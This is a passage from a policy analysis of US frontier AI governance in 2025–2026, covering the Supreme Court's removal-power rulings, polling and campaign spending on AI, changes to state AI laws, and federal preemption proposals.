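In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an "independent oversight body" license advanced AI. Industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress that year, according to Wilf-Townsend, but Congress did not enact it.

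The usual model for such a body was a commission like the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three can come from one party. The 1914 law that created it allowed the president to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. After President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a conservative commissioner, the Supreme Court upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the FTC did not exercise executive power.

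In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. A president needs officers to help carry out the laws. Those officers use the president's power, so the president must be able to dismiss them. Roberts then identified three ways the FTC exercises executive power: it makes binding rules, investigates companies and decides cases against them, and sues in federal court.

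A body that licensed frontier models would likewise set the tests, decide whether a developer had passed them and penalise developers that broke the rules. Congress could still create such a body, but a president could fire its members for approving or rejecting a model.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises the dissent. Sotomayor pointed out that no clause of the Constitution deals specifically with removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She predicted "chaos" as lower courts tried to work out which officials the ruling covers.

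### The democratic case for presidential control

Roberts's opinion also includes an argument about democracy. Voters elect the president, who appoints and dismisses officials, so when the government uses its power badly, the public knows whom to blame "and whom to fire". A president who cannot dismiss officials can disclaim responsibility for their decisions, and voters have no other way to hold those officials accountable.

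Roberts also denies that independent agencies escape politics. He cites a 2001 article in which Kagan, now one of the dissenters, observed that insulating officials from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over them. On this view, insulation only changes which politicians influence an agency, and makes it harder for voters to see who they are.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, challenged the idea of neutral experts, arguing that making policy almost always requires choosing between competing values and that technical skill cannot settle the choice. William Humphrey, the commissioner whom Roosevelt dismissed, was a former Republican congressman with close ties to the lumber industry. Gorsuch also recalled that Woodrow Wilson, an early advocate of insulated administration, thought many voters too ignorant or foolish to be trusted with administration.

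This argument applies well to frontier AI. A model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, and no test can determine how much risk the public should accept in exchange for the benefits. The people who bear that risk have a strong claim to choose who decides. A commission that had kept Biden's reporting duty after the 2024 election would have overridden a choice voters had just made.

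One reply is that voters also elect Congress, which passed the limits on removal. Sotomayor wrote that the ruling gives presidents "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", in a passage quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Another reply is that voters can only judge decisions they can see. The government had not published the June directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* examined it, and it also kept the August framework secret. This secrecy weakens the democratic case for how the administration acted in 2026, although a president could remedy it by publishing the rules, without any independent body.

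### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) allowed Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, to stay in office while her case continues. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The Court held 5–4 that judges can review such a dismissal, that the cause must be substantial, and that a governor must first have notice and a chance to respond. A social media post demanding Cook's resignation did not meet that last requirement. Trump can try again if he follows a proper procedure.

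Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. Roberts based the distinction on history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless, and it realised it would have to "tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to a separate bank. In 1791 the First Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton argued that public control would expose such a bank to "the temptations of momentary exigencies", and that even a suspicion of political manipulation could ruin its credit. A second bank followed in 1816, and Roberts treats the Federal Reserve as their successor.

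This is the oldest American form of the commitment argument. It rests on the government's need for money, which Tucker also considers more basic than the temptation to create a boom. The same history supports Posen's warning that a central bank needs political allies. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second bank's charter in 1832 and easily won re-election, and the country then had no central bank for about 80 years.

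Supporters of an AI commission could argue that, like the Federal Reserve, it would resist short-term temptations, and that suspicion that the president favoured one developer could discredit its decisions. But the Court relied on what the founders did as well as the reasons for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that future cases may depend on whether an agency has a similar precedent from the founding era. Licensing AI models has no obvious precedent of this kind. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026), calls the Federal Reserve "perhaps even a unique exception".

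Giving the job to the Federal Reserve would probably not work either. In a footnote, the majority declined to suggest that Congress could give the Fed more regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". Even the Fed's existing powers over banks may be open to challenge. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in dissent whether all of those powers are sufficiently connected to monetary policy.

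Congress has more freedom to insulate a body that cannot give orders. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and it distinguished enforcement from powers of an "investigative and informative nature". So Congress could probably protect the head of an institute that tested models and reported to legislators from removal by the president. Like Britain's climate committee, such an institute could embarrass a government but not stop it. It might also depend on developers to grant access voluntarily.

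### What protection remains

Congress can still use several other protections, but most are weaker than they look.

| Protection | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | Spread appointments over several presidencies | A president can fire members before their terms end |
| Seats for both parties | Give the opposition information and votes | A president can fire its members and leave the seats empty |
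| Fees or other separate funding | Make it harder for Congress to starve the agency | Does not protect the people who run it |
| Quorum and supermajority rules | Stop a few members from acting alone | Can also block stricter rules |
| Rule-making procedure | Slow down changes and make them public | Does not ensure enforcement |
| Civil service protection | Keep expert staff after an election | Its legal status is less certain since *Slaughter* |
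| Courts | Block unlawful decisions | Somebody must have the right to sue |

Fixed terms and party balance have lost most of their effect. As the Supreme Court observed in *Cook*, a term without protection from removal only limits how long an official can serve. Only Republicans remain on the FTC. Separate funding helps protect an agency from a hostile Congress, but a president who can replace the agency's leaders also controls how they spend the money.

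Voting rules are more promising. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before an agency can act. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to act and the president's party held three seats, the president would need at least one opposition vote. Firing the two opposition members would not help, because the remaining three could not reach four votes.

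Whether a deadlock makes the public safer depends on what the law allows when the commission does nothing. A deadlock blocks a model's release if developers need the commission's approval, but not if they can release the model unless the commission objects. Congress would have to choose between these rules, and requiring approval could also delay useful models for months.

Agencies generally have to follow set steps before they change a rule, which can slow a president down, and the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to impose those steps. The delay could be enough to make a commitment credible if it outlasts the decisions people base on the rule, as Persson and Tabellini argued about wage contracts. But in *Slaughter* the Court repeated that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue offenders, so a president who cannot quickly repeal a testing rule may stop enforcing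 it.

It is unclear whether Congress can still protect career staff from removal. Older rulings allowed it to protect some lower-ranking officials, and the Court did not say in *Slaughter* whether those rulings survive. Jones Day thinks the decision lets litigants argue that the president can remove such officials too. This matters for AI because an agency that lost its testers at each change of government would have to rebuild its expertise every few years.

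Courts offer the strongest protection, as the injunction in the Pentagon dispute and Cook's case both show, but mainly to people and companies with a claim of their own. A developer can challenge an order that shuts down its model, while a member of the public who fears an untested model may have no case. Courts can also be too slow to deal with short-lived measures such as the export controls on Anthropic, which lasted less than three weeks. Wilf-Townsend would add private auditors, overseen by a federal agency, because a president could not dismiss the auditors' leaders by letter.

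Congress could also write the most important requirements into the statute, because a president cannot repeal a law alone. Giving an AI regulator broad powers to fill in the rest has become riskier, because Congress should now expect every later president to control the regulator. Gorsuch warned that a president would probably veto any attempt to take such powers back, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him.

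## Voters, industry money and American state AI laws

Chief Justice Roberts trusts voters to punish a president who regulates badly. The concern behind the commitment argument is that politicians who want voters' support may relax rules that ought to stay in force. Condition 3 therefore depends on what voters want from AI policy and how strongly they want it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 on whether AI was developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too fast" and 8% "not fast enough", with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans.

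In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Much of that range probably comes from the wording, since a pause sounds more reasonable when it has a stated purpose and an end. Quinnipiac University asked whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated" and found 77% support. A week earlier, CBS News and YouGov left out that condition and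 found 55% overall and only 41% among Republicans.

People can easily support caution when a question mentions no drawback, so questions that include one are more informative. Four surveys did this in different ways. Gallup asked in 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development (Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a similar question about independent safety standards for companies. In *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, gave voters the case against each option before they chose. An older, undated survey by America's New Majority Project asked people about the speed of development, then asked again after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader in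 AI.

| Survey | Respondents | Choice | Stricter option | Looser option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | 80% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Support or oppose independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
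| America's New Majority Project | US voters | Limits on AI or the fastest possible development, after the prompt about China | 50% | 33% |

In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters more directly about China: would they want stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead? A majority said yes, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, and more Republicans said yes than no. A March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters found a similar result when the tradeoff was weaker American companies, but most of its respondents also wanted the country to keep its lead.

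Voters have not had to choose between safety rules and jobs in the same way, because many of them see AI as a threat to jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. The questions in the table also include slower development or a lost lead, but respondents would not notice either in their own household. A rule that raised prices or took away a tool people used at work would be a much harder test of their support.

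### How much the issue sways votes

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a Democratic-aligned polling project, reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026 and 12% wanted less. When asked to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 7% chose AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue grew as much, but more people still chose inflation and the cost of living (61%) and jobs and the economy (44%).

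The share is much smaller when people can name only one or two issues. In a July 2026 poll for the news site Puck (2026), 4% of voters called AI the first or second most important issue facing the country. In November, about four in ten voters considered the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

In a survey taken around the election, AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor. These results can both be true, because a voter can count data centres among several major factors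 and still name the cost of living as the reason for the vote. Someone who objects to a nearby data centre also may not think of that as an opinion about AI.

Politicians have to consider how many people would change their vote, as well as how many agree with them. Among 1,000 voters divided as in Navigator's poll, 660 want more regulation and 120 want less. If a politician loosened the rules and 1% of the larger group stopped voting for them, they would lose about 7 votes. If 5% of the smaller group switched to them, they would gain 6. The politician would lose only about one vote overall, despite the 54-point lead for more regulation, and a modest campaign donation could outweigh that loss.

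Voters who care may also not know which party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In a New York Times/Siena poll earlier in September, the Republicans had a small advantage on the issue (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), although the Republican president was publicly resisting calls to slow AI down.

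### Data centres on the ballot

Voters had a more direct say on data centres. Mills reports that 41 local ballot contests dealt with them on 3 November 2026, and that the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of data centres and other developments.

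These votes provide little evidence about safety rules for frontier models. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called the buildings "soulless" and said hardly anyone worked in them. These objections would remain even if every model passed its safety tests, and a town that blocks a data centre has no influence over the models companies train elsewhere.

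There may still be a connection. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings. He also noticed little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain less about any particular use of AI than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control. A politician could use that mood to build support for safety rules, but could also satisfy these voters by opposing a building.

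Electoral pressure pushed several candidates for governor towards stricter rules on data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes hard-line positions on data centres in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Greg Abbott, the defeated Texas governor, had also become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

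### What the industry's money bought

The AI industry spent heavily on the same elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Its supporters include Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. It backed candidates from both parties and wants one national policy to replace differing state laws.

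Supporters of stricter rules also received industry money. Public First, a network founded by two former members of Congress, one from each party, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's advocacy group in February 2026. Developers therefore funded campaigns both for and against stricter rules.

One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI bill and was running for Congress. The network announced its campaign against him in November 2025, while the governor was still deciding whether to sign the bill. A threat like this can deter other legislators before anyone votes, because they can see that they might face the same opposition if they sponsor a similar bill.

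Super PACs from the AI and cryptocurrency industries together spent $250 million on the midterms, but had little success in the November general election. The side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). In those twelve races, they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

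But most of that money came from crypto. A later count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts crypto's spending at $170 million, leaving roughly $80 million for the AI groups. Most of what crypto's main network spent unsuccessfully was on three Republicans, so the combined figures reflect its failures more than the AI industry's.

The AI groups' own results were also poor. Their largest general election bet lost in South Carolina, and so did most of the Republicans they supported (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a rival group, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but Democrats won control of Congress that year, so many of these candidates might have lost whatever their views on AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, does credit anger over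 data centres with helping the Democrats. The exit polls are consistent with this, since most opponents of data centres voted Democratic, though many of them would probably have done so anyway.

Political spending can be useful even when it fails to win close races. White describes how crypto groups also spread small sums across safe seats to reward loyalty and claim a high success rate. The main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of the network's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its money, and that the November results reduced that fear. The same may be true of the AI groups. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that they were already changing tactics before the election because of a backlash in both parties.

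Campaign money complicates condition 3 because it puts electoral pressure on politicians without coming from voters. A legislator may weaken a popular rule to avoid millions of dollars in attack ads, which might never mention AI. Unelected officials don't face this threat. Protecting rules from campaign money is a better reason for insulation than the idea that voters themselves want weaker rules, although companies can lobby appointed officials too.

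### How four states' laws changed

State legislatures have written most American law on frontier AI, and their bills usually became weaker before they reached the governor.

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would originally have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to supervise the largest models. In July, Anthropic asked Wiener to remove the division and to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. The legislature made both changes in August. The version it passed still required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how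 people used them.

A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The largest fine is $1 million per violation. An earlier draft required outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before the final vote. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice after the veto, and the new bill adopted their emphasis on transparency. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The state had given up its planned regulator, audit requirement and general duty of care within two years.

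New York's legislature passed a strict version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. She proposed replacing most of the text with language from California's law, then signed the bill in December after its sponsors agreed to amendments.

| | Version passed in June 2025 | After the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No specific ban |
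| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Dedicated supervisor | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The sponsors kept the reporting deadline, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and gained a supervisory office. But Governor Hochul, who asked for the weaker text, appoints the head of the department that contains the office, so it has little protection from her. She was running for re-election in 2026, and if she had simply followed the national polls, she would have had no reason to cut the fines by 90%.

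Colorado's law of May 2024 deals with discrimination by AI systems in fields such as hiring and lending, and is closer to the European rules on high-risk systems than to a frontier safety law. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. In May 2025 Polis, the state's attorney general and other Democratic politicians asked for a delay, which businesses also wanted. Legislators tried to rewrite the law at a special session in August, but technology companies, consumer groups and other interests could not agree on who should be liable when a system discriminates. The legislature then delayed the law to 30 June 2026, and later postponed it again.

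Colorado fits the readiness game better than California or New York, because each postponement gave companies a reason to expect another. The governor's public doubts about the law on the day he signed it would have had the same effect. But here too, businesses and officials asked for the delays, and there is no sign that voters did.

Illinois moved in the other direction in 2026, enacting the first law to require annual outside audits of large AI models, according to Beier and MacCarthy (2026) in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required audits but would have exposed developers to much greater legal liability. Large developers may also find audits easier to afford than smaller rivals do, and may hope that a state law they can accept will become the national model.

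The audits strengthen enforcement, but Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that none of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. An auditor may therefore be able to confirm that a company has followed its plan but not to object that the plan is too weak. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have given a court grounds to make that objection.

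There were respectable reasons for some of the changes. A company that operates in every state benefits from similar rules in each, and many supporters of regulation share Newsom's objection to judging models by size. The legislators who passed the strict versions were not insulated from political pressure and face frequent elections, yet they went further than the governors would accept.

### Whether voters would hold firm

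If voters want strict rules and organised interests want them loosened, insulating a safety body from voters removes a source of political support. The central banks in Posen's study relied on the financial sector to defend low inflation, and the most obvious group to defend AI safety rules is the public. The public is a much weaker ally than a bank lobby because it is unorganised and usually focused on other issues. But the candidates who turned against data centres, and the super PACs that changed their tactics, show that politicians notice when enough people are angry.

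The older argument is stronger if that support is shallow. Voters who rank AI far below the cost of living might quickly accept weaker rules after a Chinese breakthrough, or in a recession if politicians blamed the rules for lost jobs. In remarks that Hendrix quotes, President Trump already rejects a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the survey by America's New Majority Project, the prompt about China raised support for the fastest possible development from 19% to 33%. Half of the respondents still preferred limits, but months of alarming news would probably affect opinion more than one sentence in a questionnaire.

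Opinion could also turn if the rules began to visibly burden particular people, as mortgage limits do. AI safety rules have so far placed no visible burden on most voters. If a regulator withdrew a model that millions of people relied on for their work, those people would have an immediate interest in weaker rules, and politicians would hear from them before the next election.

On the present evidence, the first reading describes American politics better. Voters did not ask for the changes to SB 1047 or the RAISE Act, and support for regulation has grown in polls as AI has become more prominent. The circumstances in the second reading have not yet occurred, but they are plausible enough to justify some protection. A compulsory delay before anyone can loosen a safety rule would help protect the rules during a brief scare. Voters could still demand stricter rules, and could get weaker ones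 if they still wanted them after the delay.

Many Americans seem willing to limit politicians' control over AI regulation. When Navigator asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts outside both government and the industry, and 33% picked a new federal agency like the FDA. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would struggle to keep such an agency bipartisan.

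## Federal preemption of state AI laws as a promise of light regulation

Most American voters want stricter AI rules, but the best-known federal attempts to bind future AI policy would have kept state rules light. They rely on preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can use preemption to set a national standard or just to stop the states from acting. A ban on state laws is also a commitment device, but it protects developers from rules that legislators and voters may want later. The flood plain argument applies to lax rules as well as strict ones, and it doesn't establish which of them a government should bind itself to.

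| Proposal | What it would stop states from doing | For how long | What it offered in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforcing most laws aimed at AI | Ten years, or five in a compromise version | Almost nothing |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing directly, but states risked lawsuits and the loss of some broadband funds | Until a president revokes it | No federal safety duties |
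| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Specifically regulating how companies develop AI models | Three years | Federal reporting duties and outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models | No end date in the official summary | Similar duties, plus emergency powers |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Keeping rules weaker than the federal ones | Full text not yet published | A federal minimum that states can exceed |

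### From a moratorium to a federal minimum

The moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, while sparing laws that made AI easier to use. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI notes that it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

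Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, sees the episode as evidence of persistent pressure to centralise authority. By November 2025, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering another attempt at preemption, this time through the annual defence bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld part of a federal broadband programme's money from any state whose AI rules the administration judged "onerous". Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order is also a weak promise to developers, since the next president can revoke it as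 easily as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

Many states kept regulating. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA, a technology trade association, had asked him to veto it. But Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it and before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version, which relies mainly on notices, removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado's governor and businesses had wanted a weaker law since 2024.

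In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had wanted more oversight of AI, proposed a draft bill. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but left states free to regulate how people use them. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the federal government within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Licensed auditors would have checked every six months whether each developer's safeguards were adequate, which none of the state laws requires.

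Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. Bullock expects them to apply it to more than the three frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's own office said the draft would also displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bullock would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which a federal audit duty replaces state audit duties and nothing else. This is a fair test of any such trade because it compares what the public gains with what it gives up.

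OpenAI published its own blueprint that week, proposing "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the parts that state frontier laws share, then preempt those laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to test new models before release but could not block them, and developers could release a model if its tests were late. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that Congress could preempt state laws years before the federal tests exist. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail. The two companies agree on the need for federal rules, but not on how strict they should be.

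Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its ban on new state duties covers only three areas of frontier safety and, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), preserves laws that apply to everyone, protect children or regulate the use of AI. On 19 November Trahan proposed also preserving stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text was still unpublished ten days later. Congress had not passed any of these measures by then, and Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January.

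### The investors' case

A developer spends most of the money for a training run before the model earns anything, and cannot recover it if a state then forbids the model's release. The owner of a power station faces the same hold-up risk. Because a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, and any of fifty legislatures could change those rules. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. A company has to review all of them to learn which ones apply to it, though the total doesn't show how many would have affected a frontier developer.

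A data centre is an even longer-term investment, although its owner can rent the computers to other customers if one model fails. The rules that most threaten data centres concern land, water and electricity. A law that stops states from regulating model development would do little to stop a town from refusing planning permission. The preemption bills therefore protect training runs much better than data centres.

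There is little direct evidence that regulatory uncertainty has slowed AI investment. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. This forecast depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity and does not measure what state laws have already prevented.

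*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) describes a $2.5 trillion fall in the value of technology companies in the days after the November 2026 elections and links it to the Democrats' coming control of Congress. But the fall does not show that anyone cancelled a data centre, and investors had other reasons to worry, including the debts that the Bank of England warned about that month. Investors may also have feared strict rules more than uncertain ones.

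*Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that when Trump backed the November 2025 attempt at preemption, he claimed that AI investment had made the American economy the "hottest" in the world. If he was right, investment boomed while states were passing more than a hundred AI laws a year. Those laws might have slowed investment, but they did not stop it.

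### Stable, light or predictable

The campaign for preemption combines three different promises about the rules: they will be stable, so that a developer faces the same duties next year as today; they will be light; and they will change only by a known procedure, such as public notice, a waiting period and court review. Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road", though clear rules can be very burdensome. The White House asked in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but light rules can change suddenly.

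Suppose a training run costs 100 and the model will earn 130. A strict law requires safety tests that cost 10, but a developer that passes them can be sure its model will stay on the market. Without the law, the developer saves the 10, but there is a one-in-four chance that officials will take the model offline halfway through its life after a scare. The model would then earn only 65, and the developer would lose 35.

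| Rules | Developer's average profit | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict and stable | 20 | 20 |
| Light but unpredictable | 13.75 | −35 |
| Light and stable | 30 | 30 |

The strict law is better for the developer if the chance of a shutdown is above about 15%. It is also safer for a bank that has lent the developer 80, because the bank could lose 15 after a shutdown and would get none of the extra profit if the light rules held. But if the tests cost 40, nobody would train the model under the strict law, however stable it was.

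Developers would prefer rules that are both light and stable, and they benefit from calling that combination simply "certainty". But the need to recover a large investment justifies only protection against unexpected changes, not the extra 10 a developer would make by skipping the tests.

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have promised light regulation by the states but left the federal government free to act unexpectedly. It would not have prevented the Commerce Department from forcing Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026. Bullock objects that the government relied on legal powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process.

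The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could restrict it by emergency order, but would have to state the reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The power is severe, with fines of up to $10 million a day, but an investor could plan for it much more easily than for the June directive.

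Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a stricter design. Its president, Brad Carson, attacked the June draft for turning a minimum standard into a ceiling. In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the government would set minimum safety standards and revise them on a fixed cycle. Technical requirements could change, but the margin of safety could never fall below the level already set. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would know when the standards might change and that the margin of safety would not shrink, but not exactly what the next version would require. States could still go further, so companies would not get the single rulebook they want.

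Both plans rely on deadlines, published reasons and courts for predictability, rather than on an agency insulated from politicians. The sponsors of the June draft also relied on agreement between the parties, arguing that AI policy "can only be built to last if it’s written by both parties". A party that wins an election has less reason to repeal a law it helped to write.

### Promises to other countries

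Trade agreements are another way to commit to light rules. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 bars each country from requiring companies from the other two to hand over their software's source code, or algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of selling the software there. A regulator or court can still demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection, as long as it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.

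Canada could therefore ask an American developer for source code after a serious incident, but might breach the agreement if it demanded the code of every foreign model before release. The clause does not stop the United States from inspecting its own developers, and regulators can run many safety tests without reading code. It is also unclear whether a model's weights count as source code, since training produces them rather than a programmer.

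Such a clause is harder to undo than an ordinary law. A country that wants to escape it must persuade its partners to amend the agreement, or leave with six months' notice and give up the agreement's other benefits. In October 2023 the Biden administration stopped supporting a similar clause in talks at the World Trade Organization because it wanted room to debate technology regulation at home, but the commitment the United States had already made to Mexico and Canada remained in force.

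### Which mistakes can be corrected

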